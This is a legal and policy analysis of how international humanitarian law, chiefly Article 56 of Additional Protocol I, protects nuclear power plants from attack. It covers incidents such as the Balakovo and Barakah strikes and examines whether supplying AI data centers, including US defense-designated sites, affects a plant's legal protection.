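KSL said no damage was reported that day to the Balakovo nuclear plant or the nearby hydroelectric station. Governor Busargin said in the morning that all infrastructure in Balakovo was working normally, according to Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper. That presumably included the nuclear plant, though he did not mention it specifically. His statement was very broad, given that houses had lost power overnight and Sberbank would soon confirm a strike on its data center.

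Neither Rosatom, which runs the plant, nor the IAEA appears to have issued a statement about the plant after the strike. Fire Point's post was only about the data center, and Ukrainian coverage focused on Sberbank, the government platform and the steel mill. No one on the Ukrainian side said publicly that they had considered the reactors before the attack.

The lack of reports is mild evidence that nothing happened at the Balakovo plant. Russia quickly publicized even minor drone incidents at its Kursk plant, and a hit on Balakovo or a loss of its off-site power would have given Moscow a stronger complaint. A minor disturbance, such as a short drop in voltage on the local grid, might well have gone unreported, because the IAEA has no permanent team at Balakovo and depends on Russia for information.

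### What one strike can show

A nuclear plant in the same city did not prevent an attack on the data center. Any protection a reactor gives nearby data centers is therefore incomplete, even for those it powers. The attack does not show whether a nuclear plant makes such attacks rarer or smaller.

Balakovo came last of the four October strikes, but this is weak evidence that Ukraine hesitated because of the reactors. The Yandex sites had supercomputers that were already training AI models, while Sberbank's was not due until 2027, so Ukraine had good reason to hit Yandex first even if it never considered the reactors.

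It is not known how Ukraine's planners weighed the nuclear risk. They may have decided that an accident was very unlikely because the data center was several kilometers from the reactors and VVER-1000 reactors have strong containments. Or they may have seen some danger and accepted it, because the target was valuable and Russia had been attacking data centers in Kyiv for three weeks. Planners who relied on distance would probably be more careful about a data center at a reactor's fence, while planners who knowingly accepted the risk might attack it anyway.

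If the drone that damaged the hangar was aimed at the data center, it missed by about 200 meters. At Balakovo, that didn't affect the reactors, but on a campus a few hundred meters from a nuclear plant, a drone that far off target could hit the switchyard or the equipment that supplies the plant's safety systems. The hangar may itself have been a target, though. The cause of the damage to apartment buildings is also unclear, because it could have come from drones that missed, were brought down by air defenses, or were aimed at something else nearby.

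## What does international law say about attacking nuclear plants?

International law forbids most attacks on nuclear power plants. In wars between countries, the main ban is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty added to the Geneva Conventions. It binds only countries that have joined the treaty. Russia and Ukraine have, so the ban applies in full at Zaporizhzhia. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, so it does not govern the war in which projectiles landed near the Bushehr reactor. All three must still follow customary law, the rules that states have come to accept as binding through general practice, but it gives nuclear plants less special protection.

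### What Article 56 bans

An army may attack only military objectives. Article 52 of the Protocol defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage at the time. Most nuclear plants mainly supply homes and businesses, so they are civilian objects that an army may not attack. *Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022), by two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that an army in doubt must presume that a plant is civilian.

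Article 56 also protects a plant that has become a military objective, for example by powering an army's operations. In the text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, which keeps the treaty's official records, paragraph 1 bans attacking "dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations" if the attack may release "dangerous forces" (radioactive material, in the case of a nuclear plant) and so cause "severe losses among the civilian population."

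The ordinary rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so a commander who expects a large advantage may accept considerable harm. Article 56 doesn't allow this trade-off. *Attacking Dams*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, calls it "an absolute standard, not a relative one." A post on the German law blog Völkerrechtsblog says nuclear plants may be attacked in some circumstances if the military advantage outweighs the danger. That is roughly the position of countries outside the Protocol, but parties to the Protocol must meet the much narrower exception in paragraph 2 of Article 56.

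The word "may" also makes the ban broad. Zeith and Giorgou read it to mean that the attacker must be able to rule out a release that causes severe losses, even an unlikely one. They say planners should consider the weapon, the state of the plant's safety systems and staff, its off-site power, the amount of radioactive material and the number of people nearby. By that standard, an attack on the equipment that powers a running reactor's cooling would almost always be illegal. Some attacks, such as a small strike on an outlying building, fall outside the article but are still illegal if the target is civilian.

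The Protocol doesn't say how many deaths count as "severe losses." Zeith and Giorgou include people who would die years later from radiation or contaminated food. After the Fukushima accident, UNSCEAR found no deaths or illnesses among the public that it could attribute to radiation, but more than 2,000 people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement. An attacker could argue that a release on that scale would not cause severe losses. Evacuation deaths should probably count, because they result from the release, but no court has decided the question.

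### Military objectives near a plant

Paragraph 1 of Article 56 also prohibits attacks on other military objectives "at or in the vicinity" of a plant, such as a missile launcher parked beside it, if the attack may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The choice of weapon can therefore decide whether an attack is legal. Ukraine's drone attack on a Russian rocket launcher and tents at Zaporizhzhia in July 2022 probably complied with Article 56 if the drones were too small to damage anything the reactors needed. An artillery barrage on the same launcher might not have complied.

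The treaty doesn't define "vicinity," but a substation 100 km from a plant is clearly too far away. Article 56 therefore doesn't cover an attack on the national grid that leaves several plants without off-site power, which is one of the more likely ways for a war to cause a nuclear accident. Russia's strikes in November 2022 cut off-site power to Ukraine's working plants. The general rules still applied to those strikes, including the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. A planner who knows that the grid supplies reactors ought to count the nuclear risk, but that risk has to be weighed against the military advantage, like any other harm to civilians.

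The article also covers only attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the enemy. Threatening a plant's operators or blocking its diesel deliveries can be just as dangerous but may not count as an attack. Other rules cover some of these dangers. Zeith and Giorgou argue that whoever controls a plant must maintain its backup generators, let staff work without coercion, and shut the plant down if it cannot run safely.

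A report from Yale Law School found evidence that Russian forces at Zaporizhzhia had violated Article 56, including paragraph 5, which requires armies to try not to place military objectives near a plant. It cautioned that the testimonies lacked detail and that a firmer conclusion would need more evidence. The case is strongest on paragraph 5, because IAEA inspectors saw the military vehicles in the turbine halls. The treaty allows troops and light defenses whose only purpose is to protect a plant, and Russia says its forces at Zaporizhzhia fit that description.

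### When a plant loses its protection

Under paragraph 2, a nuclear plant loses its special protection only if its electricity gives military operations "regular, significant and direct support" and an attack is "the only feasible way" to end that support. The same test applies to nearby military objectives, except that any kind of military use can count, not just supplying electricity.

Zeith and Giorgou, drawing on the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, interpret each part strictly:

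- Regular support is continuous or at least frequent. Power that reaches an army by accident or now and then does not count.
- Significant support is large enough to have a real effect on operations.
- Direct support has a close and immediate link to the fighting. Supplying a shared grid that the army also uses is not direct support, and neither is supplying arms factories.

On this reading, almost no existing plant could lose its protection, because nearly all of them feed a shared grid. But Janakan Muthukumar, a doctoral researcher in law, warns in *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the exception is "too pliable if read loosely" and argues that general claims about a plant's military importance should never be enough. The worry is reasonable, since the treaty doesn't mention shared grids and the attacker is the first to interpret it.

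The "only feasible way" condition requires the attacker to look for alternatives. Zeith and Giorgou suggest a warning with a deadline, or disabling the part of the distribution network that carries power to the military user. They acknowledge that the second option has risks, because damage to the wrong line could cut the plant's off-site power and start the kind of accident that Article 56 is meant to prevent. Several countries also interpret "feasible" flexibly. Germany and Ireland declared that it means what is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, and Canada made a similar declaration.

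Even if a plant loses its special protection, the ordinary rules still apply under Article 56(3) of Additional Protocol I. The attacker must respect proportionality and take "all practical precautions" against a release. Zeith and Giorgou find it difficult to imagine an attack that spreads radioactive contamination and still follows those rules, because nobody can control where the wind carries it.

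### Nuclear sites that Article 56 leaves out

Article 56 covers nuclear stations that generate electricity. It does not cover research reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or fuel stores away from a power station, although a spent fuel pool at a plant is most naturally read as part of the station. The governments that negotiated the treaty deliberately kept the list of protected sites short. Some pushed unsuccessfully for a broader one that included oil storage, according to the Lieber Institute.

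So the article would not have protected the Osirak research reactor in 1981 or Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, even if every country involved had joined the Protocol. Chernobyl is a harder case because its last reactor stopped generating electricity in 2000, and a lawyer could argue that it is no longer a generating station. Zaporizhzhia has generated nothing for the grid since 2022, but it is still a power station that its occupiers intend to restart, so it almost certainly remains covered.

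The omission is easy to defend for enrichment plants, which can't melt down, but harder to defend for sites that hold large amounts of spent fuel. Muthukumar proposes ranking nuclear sites by the harm an attack could cause, with operating power plants, high-risk spent fuel pools and some reprocessing and waste sites at the top.

### War crimes, civil wars and customary law

An attack can violate Article 56 without being a war crime. Article 85(3)(c) makes an attack on a nuclear plant a grave breach, the Protocol's most serious category of violation, only if the attacker acts willfully, knows that the attack will cause excessive harm to civilians, and causes death or serious injury. An attack that cuts a reactor's off-site power and hurts nobody is not a grave breach, however dangerous it was. The statute of the International Criminal Court has no separate crime of attacking a nuclear plant,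 so a prosecutor there would have to rely on its general bans on attacking civilian objects and causing excessive harm.

Additional Protocol II, also from 1977, applies to civil wars in which rebels control territory. Its Article 15 repeats the ban on attacking nuclear power stations. The article is stricter than Article 56 because it has no exception for plants that power an army, but it doesn't cover military objectives nearby.

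Customary law binds countries that have joined neither treaty. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, concludes that armies must take "particular care" if they attack a nuclear power station or another installation near one, to avoid a radioactive release and severe civilian losses. This rule is much weaker than Article 56 and assumes that an attack on a plant can be lawful if the plant is a military objective.

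Lawyers and governments disagree about whether customary law goes this far, or further. Some lawyers believe the Protocol's whole ban has become customary, because most countries have joined the Protocol and many repeat the ban in their military manuals. But the ICRC's study did not go that far, and several of the strongest military powers have refused to accept an absolute ban. The US government has also criticized the study for relying too much on manuals and too little on what armies do in war.

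The dispute makes no difference for most plants. Customary law forbids all countries and armed groups from attacking civilian objects, so an attack on a plant like Barakah is illegal unless the attacker can show that the plant was contributing to military action.

### Which countries have joined

About 175 countries are parties to Additional Protocol I. The table covers the countries most relevant to the attacks so far, along with China, India, Pakistan, Britain and France. The dates are from the Dutch Treaty Database.

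| Country | Status | Statement that affects Article 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Ratified in 1989 | None |
| Ukraine | Ratified in 1990 | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Joined in 1983 | Not obliged to apply the Protocol toward Israel |
| Iraq | Joined in 2010 | None |
| China | Joined in 1983 | None |
| Britain | Ratified in 1998 | No absolute protection for plants |
| France | Joined in 2001 | No absolute protection for plants |
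| United States | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Not a party |
| Iran | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Not a party |
| Pakistan | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Not a party |
| Israel | Never signed | Not a party |
| India | Never signed | Not a party |

The Emirati statement appears in the list of reservations kept by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. The statement probably matters less now, because it rested on the Emirates' refusal to recognize Israel, and they recognized Israel in 2020. China's only reservation concerns extradition.

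The Protocol applies only between countries that have accepted it. Whether Article 56 covered the strike on Barakah therefore depends on who launched the drones, which nobody has proved. The Emirates and Iraq are parties, but Iran is not, and militias can't join because the treaty is open only to states. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, so the Protocol applies between them, but enforcement is weak there too. The Protocol set up a commission to investigate serious violations, but Russia withdrew its general consent to the commission's inquiries in 2019.

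Britain and France joined the Protocol with declarations that weaken the ban. Britain declared that it "cannot undertake to grant absolute protection" to installations that may contribute to an enemy's war effort, according to *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). It promised to take all due precautions against severe civilian losses and to attack such installations directly only with high-level command approval. France made nearly the same declaration, without the promise about command approval. It had already warned in the 1970s that it would not let the Protocol limit its right of self-defense, according to the ICRC's *Statement at the Diplomatic Conference*.

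"May contribute" to a war effort is a much easier test to meet than "regular, significant and direct support." A plant that supplies arms factories over the grid would keep its protection under Article 56 as the ICRC reads it, but could lose it under the British and French declarations. In effect, British and French forces are bound by something close to proportionality. However, Britain's reservation about reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law, does not extend to Article 56, so Britain may not attack a nuclear plant in reprisal.

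### The American objections

President Ronald Reagan decided in 1987 not to ask the Senate to approve Protocol I. His main objection was that it gave too much protection to guerrilla fighters, but the government also objected to Article 56. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 1988 that the article would forbid any attack that might cause severe losses, however important the target or careful the attacker. He also thought the article's exception made little sense on a modern grid, where nobody can say which plant's electricity reaches which customer. And because the exception mentions only electric power, a plant that made plutonium for nuclear weapons would keep its protection.

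The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015, also treats attacks on nuclear plants as permissible if they comply with the ordinary rules, including distinction (the duty to attack only military objectives) and proportionality. The manual adds that the greater danger to civilians may call for extra precautions, such as attacking when the weather would limit the spread of radioactive material. In practice this is close to the ICRC's customary rule of "particular care," so the main disagreement is over whether a plant can ever be off limits regardless of its military value.

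Zeith and Giorgou's interpretation resolves the point about the grid. If nobody can trace a plant's power to a military user, an attacker can't show direct support and must leave the plant alone. Sofaer would presumably have objected that this could make a plant that sustains an enemy's war effort almost immune from attack. The plutonium objection is a fair criticism of the text, but an attack on a fueled reactor would endanger the same civilians whatever the reactor was making.

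Relying on proportionality is also difficult in practice. A commander has to estimate the harm to civilians before attacking, and Muthukumar argues that this is often impossible in severe nuclear cases because nobody can know in advance how much radioactive material will escape, where it will go or how long it will stay. A flat ban removes the need for that estimate. It also makes some military sense. *A Case for Military Proportionality*, published by the US Army War College, notes that contamination can hamper an army's own operations and that mass evacuations can slow its movements.

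The best argument for the American position is that an absolute ban may reward an army for hiding behind a reactor. Russia's use of the Zaporizhzhia plant gives this argument some support, since Ukraine held back its artillery while Russian launchers were there. But Ukraine still attacked a launcher there with drones, and Article 56 did not require it to ignore targets it could hit safely. The United States bombed Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha in 1991 but has never bombed a working nuclear power plant, and its restraint so far has not depended on the treaty.

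### UN resolutions and agreements between states

The UN Security Council's main precedent is Resolution 487, which all members, including the United States, voted for in June 1981 after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to compensation, but it imposed no sanctions. The resolution concerned Israel's use of force against another country, which is a separate question from how armies must fight once a war has begun.

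The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, adopted resolutions in 1985 and 1990 stating that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's own statute. The resolutions cover much more than Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including enrichment plants and research reactors, but they are not binding. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, often cites them. In September 2025, Iran proposed a new resolution against such attacks with support from Russia and China, then withdrew it after what Western diplomats described as heavy American lobbying.

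The seven pillars, which Grossi set out in March 2022, cover the slow ways war can endanger a plant, which Article 56 mostly misses. They are the plant's physical integrity, working safety and security systems, staff who can do their jobs without undue pressure, secure off-site power, reliable supplies, radiation monitoring and emergency plans, and communication with the regulator. But they are a standard for judging safety, and a country that fails to meet them does not necessarily break the law. The five principles for Zaporizhzhia are stricter than the Protocol on one point. They rule out heavy weapons at the plant, whereas the Protocol only requires parties to "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives nearby.

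India and Pakistan have their own binding agreement, which they signed in 1988 and which took effect in 1991. Each promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly, or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers power stations, research reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and stores of radioactive material, with no exception for military use. The two governments have exchanged lists of their sites every January 1 since 1992, through the Kargil war of 1999 and repeated crises since.

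The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations is probably the best evidence that enemies outside Protocol I can accept a broad ban. It works partly because both countries have plants that could be attacked, and wind could carry fallout from either country into the other. It doesn't show that a country without reactors, or one far from its enemy, would accept the same terms. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, also bans its parties from attacking nuclear installations there.

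### Reactions to the attack on Barakah

The United Nations reported that Denmark, Panama, France and Pakistan strongly condemned the strike on Barakah when the Security Council met about it in May 2026, and that Pakistan's delegate called the inviolability of civilian nuclear sites "a well-established international norm." The Emirates called the attack a "red line." On May 26 the Council condemned the strike as a "flagrant violation of international law," the Arms Control Association reported.

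The members agreed much less about who had broken the norm before. The American delegate asked what "responsible [and] sane nation" would send drones into a working nuclear plant, and blamed Iran. Russia replied that this was not the first attack on a civilian nuclear facility and pointed to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025. China agreed with much of this. Neither government was neutral, and Russia had by then occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant for more than four years.

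UN Geneva's *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called attacks on nuclear installations "a violation of international law." That is true of the Barakah attack and of nearly any attack on a civilian plant, but as a general rule it goes further than the treaties do, because it leaves out the exceptions in Article 56 and the narrower law that applies to countries not bound by it. World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants* quotes Grossi's accurate statement to the Council that nuclear plants "are protected under international humanitarian law," the formal name for the law of war.

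The strike came about three weeks into the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy but has no rule against attacking nuclear plants. At each review, its members try to adopt a joint statement by consensus. In 2010 they agreed that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities endanger safety and raise serious legal concerns. In 2022 Russia blocked the final text, which included passages about Zaporizhzhia. Because any member can block the statement, the conference is poorly suited to condemning a member that has attacked or occupied a plant.

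### Is the norm eroding?

Attacks on or near nuclear plants have become common since 2022, and no one has faced trial for any of them. Governments have also become less united in condemning them. All 15 Security Council members voted for a resolution condemning the bombing of Osirak in 1981, but the Council adopted no such resolution after the much larger strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, when one of the attackers held a veto.

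Hardly any government defends attacks on working power reactors. Russia and Ukraine each deny the attacks on Zaporizhzhia and blame the other. Russia denied sending the drone that hit Chernobyl, and nobody claimed responsibility for the attack on Barakah. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within it. Denials are also evidence for a rule, since a government has little reason to deny something it considers acceptable.

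Attackers can easily deny a strike, especially when nobody can prove where a drone came from. A norm that attackers only claim to respect may not protect a plant for long. What governments are willing to admit also matters. Israel and the United States openly claimed their strikes on Iran's enrichment plants and defended them as necessary to stop a nuclear weapon. The norm against attacking enrichment plants has clearly weakened, while the norm against striking a working power reactor still seems strong.

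The equipment and people that keep a reactor safe are less secure than the reactor itself. Russia openly attacks Ukraine's power grid and says the strikes are legitimate because the grid supplies energy to the military, although they have repeatedly left reactors dependent on diesel generators. Russia does not need to deny these strikes because few governments treat a strike on a distant substation as an attack on a nuclear plant.

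## Does supplying an AI data center change a plant's legal protection?

Selling power to an AI data center rarely changes a nuclear plant's legal protection. Even if the data center does military work and an enemy may lawfully attack it, the law judges an attack on the plant separately, under stricter rules. The plant's protection is less clear if it was built mainly to power a military data center, because an enemy could trace its electricity to one military user. A nearby plant also gives a military data center some protection, but only against attacks that might endanger the plant.

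### When a data center is a military objective

Under the usual test, a data center is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just Security article by law-of-war scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, applies this test to the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that a data center would qualify if it processed military intelligence, supported operational planning or ran military AI, but not if it only stored personnel records for park rangers.

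The test for a military objective applies to each building, not to the company that owns it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle won a joint Pentagon cloud contract, but Klonowska and Schmitt argue that a contract alone doesn't make a company's data centers military objectives. Nobody has published evidence that any army used the Amazon sites in the Gulf. The Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, which makes military data less likely to be in the Gulf and more likely to be in data centers inside the United States, where most of the nuclear deals are.

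Outsiders can rarely find out what a data center is running. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) explains that cloud companies move work between sites according to demand and keep the details secret for security and commercial reasons. An attacker must check before attacking and treat a data center as civilian if doubt remains. Iranian state television said Iran struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. That is no defense, because an army may not attack a building to learn whether it is a lawful target.

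Many data centers serve military and civilian customers at once. The law has no category between civilian object and military objective, so under the prevailing view a building with important military work inside is a military objective as a whole. When judging whether an attack is proportionate, the United States and Israel do not count the loss of civilian servers in such a building as civilian harm, while the ICRC does. On a campus of several buildings, only the structures in military use can be military objectives, according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. A hall running military AI beside a nuclear plant therefore doesn't make the neighboring halls or the reactor lawful targets.

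Experts also disagree about how backup copies affect the military advantage of destroying a server. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that destroying a server may bring no definite advantage if the same information exists elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think some advantage remains, but so little that it justifies less civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, leaves backups out of the assessment altogether. Klonowska and Schmitt's position seems the most workable for AI, because an enemy who destroys scarce chips gains something even if every file survives.

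### AI that may matter in a later war

An enemy might want to destroy a data center because of what the models trained there could do in a future war. The legal definition of a military objective covers an object's "purpose," meaning its intended future use, as well as its present use. According to Just Security, an attacker needs reliable evidence that the military will use the object, not just that it could.

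In July 2026, Ukraine struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Zelenskyy said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. They were military objectives if they regularly passed parts to the military, but civilian if they only held ordinary electronics that the military might someday buy.

A company training a general AI model is usually more like the retailer with unsold parts. Its government's armed forces may license the model later, but that is only a possibility. The case changes if the military has already reserved the compute or ordered the model for its operations. Past training doesn't count either, as Klonowska and Schmitt point out. Once an army is running a finished model elsewhere, destroying the data center that trained it doesn't stop the army from using it.

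Alcala and Nasu take a broader view of which data centers can be targeted. They think military ownership of a data center's equipment, or a contract for its military use, can be enough to show intended military use. They also suggest computers with exceptional processing power might qualify as an alternative source of computing for the military. Their example is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that simulates nuclear weapons. But the government bought El Capitan for that work, so it is a poor guide to a commercial AI campus. Unless some evidence of military plans is also required, this argument could make a data center a target simply because of its computing power. Alcala and Nasu themselves warn against presuming that any such site is a lawful target.

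Most governments accept a "war-fighting" reading, under which a military objective must help the enemy's forces fight, for example by supplying them with fuel or weapons. The United States also includes "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Just Security reports that most states and commentators reject this addition because nearly every productive business could be said to sustain a war. A large AI industry would be an obvious candidate for the war-sustaining category if it provided much of a country's export income or tax revenue. The United States would then find it awkward to object if an enemy used the same argument to justify attacking American data centers.

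### Could military computing cost the plant its protection?

A plant can lose its special protection only under the narrow exception in Article 56, which requires regular, significant and direct support for military operations. Power for a military data center would easily count as regular, because the data center runs day and night. Significance depends on how much the power affects operations, so a few megawatts used to choose targets could count, while hundreds of megawatts for ordinary cloud services would not.

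It is harder to show that the plant's support is direct, since Zeith and Giorgou don't count power for arms factories as direct support. The Intercept (2026) suggested that server farms may now have the same status as factories that build bombs and warplanes. If that is right, an enemy may lawfully attack the data center but not the plant that powers it. The comparison fits a data center that trains military models for use elsewhere. One that runs targeting software during a battle is more like a command post, and supplying its electricity comes closer to direct support. It's uncertain how a court would draw this line.

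The exception also requires that an attack be the "only feasible way" to end the support, which protects the plant in nearly every case. An enemy who wants to stop the computing can usually act against the data center, which is more lightly built than a reactor and contains no nuclear fuel. Most large data centers also have backup generators, so an attack on the plant might not stop the computing at once.

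For a nuclear power plant itself, the exception in Article 56 concerns the electricity it supplies, not computing done at the site. A military data center inside the plant's fence would count as a separate objective nearby. Lasley's (2025) argument that states forfeit protection for their nuclear facilities if they develop cyberweapons on the same computer infrastructure therefore goes too far for power plants. Lasley is more convincing in arguing that a state that mixes nuclear facilities and cyberweapons development in this way owes its civilians extra safeguards.

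Supplying a data center also changes little under the American view, because the Pentagon already holds that power stations usually qualify as military objectives. Lawfire's *Is attacking the electricity infrastructure used by civilians always a war crime?* (2022) quotes the Pentagon's reasoning that a country at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. Supplying a military data center would mainly increase the military advantage an attacker could weigh against civilian harm.

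### Could the plant protect the data center?

A nearby nuclear plant adds little legal protection to a civilian data center, because attacking the data center is already illegal. It can add more to a military data center, because Article 56 also covers military objectives near a plant. That protection depends on the weapon used, as it did for the Russian launcher at Zaporizhzhia, and on the distance between the two sites and any equipment they share.

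This protection also weakens as the data center becomes more important to the enemy's operations. The exception for nearby objectives covers any kind of military use, so a data center that runs targeting software could lose its protection much more easily than the plant that powers it.

Article 56 also bans reprisals against nuclear plants and the military objectives near them, and the Protocol bans reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers therefore can't be lawful just because, as Ukraine says, they respond to strikes in Kyiv. Each data center must itself qualify as a military objective.

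### How much indirect harm an attacker must count

For countries outside the Protocol, a nearby plant protects a military data center mainly by adding to the civilian harm an attacker must weigh. Under the Pentagon's manual, attackers count foreseeable harm that is immediate or direct, such as hospital deaths very soon after a power station stops, but not "remote" harm. The ICRC wants attackers to count longer chains of effects. According to Just Security, it is beyond dispute that they must look past the immediate blast, although how far is unclear.

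A strike on a data center could damage equipment it shares with a nuclear plant, and radioactive material might be released only days later, after the plant's emergency diesel generators had failed. An American lawyer might call that release remote, but a planner could hardly call it unforeseeable, because fuel melted at Fukushima after the plant lost power and the IAEA has warned of the same danger at Zaporizhzhia for years. The planner could still give the risk little weight if the plant had working generators and plenty of diesel.

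The nuclear danger is in one way easier to foresee than the other effects of attacking a data center. Attackers seldom know which hospitals or banks depend on a given data center, but they can see a reactor on a map. Klonowska and Schmitt add that losing access to a bank account counts only if it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Muthukumar proposes that planners record in advance how radiation might escape, what alternatives they have, and what evidence supports any exception they rely on. He also wants them to prefer temporary or reversible measures where these would work. The treaties do not explicitly require a written assessment, but one would make a later investigation much easier.

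### Four cases

Microsoft's contract with the Crane Clean Energy Center is typical of deals in which data centers buy nuclear power over the grid. On Zeith and Giorgou's reading, supplying a shared grid is not direct support, so a plant with such a contract would keep its special protection wherever Article 56 applies, even if its customer did military work. The contract does not extend this protection to Microsoft's data centers, because they are not in the plant's vicinity.

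A data center a few kilometers from a plant, like Sberbank's in Balakovo, is harder to judge. A drone strike at that distance is unlikely to cause a release from the reactor unless it damages power lines that the plant needs, so Article 56 probably didn't forbid the strike on Sberbank's site. It is less clear whether the site was a military objective at all. Nothing in Sberbank's known plans for it was military in itself, so Ukraine would need evidence that Russia's armed forces were using the site or were going to.

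Suppose a 2,500 MW nuclear plant supplies a 960 MW campus through a private line, and one of the campus's 20 equal buildings runs military AI. That building uses 48 MW, about 2 percent of the plant's output. An enemy may be able to treat it as a military objective, but not the other 19. Because the line is private, the plant's owner can't argue that nobody knows where the electricity goes. The plant would still keep its protection, since attacking it would not be the only feasible way to stop the work in one building. The building would also have some protection against weapons that might endanger the reactor.

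As a side effect, Talen's switch to grid supply at Susquehanna makes it harder to argue legally that the plant directly supports one customer. The advantage is modest because the data center campus hasn't moved.

A reactor has the weakest legal protection when it is on a government site and mainly serves a military AI center. The shared-grid argument does not apply, and if the center runs live operations, the reactor's support is regular, probably significant and arguably direct. The reactor's only clear protection would then be the condition that an attack be the "only feasible way" to end that support. Because the United States is not a party to the Protocol, an enemy attacking an American site would not have to meet that condition. It would have to meet only the customary duty of "particular care" and the ordinary rules.

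### The 2025 US order

The United States has started to plan such sites. On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025). It tells the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centers at Energy Department sites, or operated in coordination with them, as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. The power supply they need, nuclear or not, then counts as "defense critical electric infrastructure." The order also sets a goal of having an advanced reactor running at a department site within 30 months, by November 2027.

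Little of this infrastructure exists yet. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* named Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites. Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, is to get a $100 billion data center complex with its own gas and battery plant, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). Aalo is building its small reactor at the Idaho laboratory.

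The largest plan that includes nuclear power is at Savannah River. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there. The lease is not final. NNSA (2026) describes a 1,000 MW data center with about 2,000 MW of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear. The announcement cites the 2025 order but does not call the data center a critical defense facility.

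An adversary's lawyers would probably cite such a designation as an American admission that the data center matters to defense and that the reactor exists to serve it. They could use it as evidence of "purpose" even before any military work began, and could also cite the Pentagon's own views on power stations and war-sustaining industry.

The designation comes from a U.S. law meant to keep electricity flowing to important sites, and it cannot replace the test in the law of war. An attacker would still have to show that the target effectively contributed to military action and that attacking it offered a definite military advantage at the time. But the designation could make it harder to rely on the rule that an object counts as civilian when its status is in doubt. It would be much weaker evidence that a reactor directly supports military operations, or that attacking it is the only feasible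 way to end that support.

### Where states should put military computing

Article 56(5) requires parties to the Protocol to try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear plants, apart from defenses for the plant itself. Article 58 also requires them, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, try to move civilians away from such objectives, and take other precautions against the effects of attacks. Zeith and Giorgou say planners should consider these duties when they build a plant. If a military objective has to be close, it should be outside the plant's grounds. The United States is not bound by these articles, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians.

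A commercial data center beside a reactor doesn't conflict with Article 56(5), because it isn't a military objective. It could quickly become one, with no new construction, if its operator moved military work into it. The article was written with troops and weapons in mind, but its purpose suggests that it should cover this kind of change too. A government that takes the article seriously would therefore need to control what work runs in such a data center, as well as what gets built there.

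South Korea keeps sensitive defense data in a dedicated center, and Klonowska and Schmitt report that North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty to take feasible precautions requires such physical separation. Israel argues that commercial cloud companies offer better computing than state-owned data centers can, so a government could claim that full separation isn't feasible. That argument is weaker for a campus beside a reactor, because a large cloud company can usually run the military work at another site.

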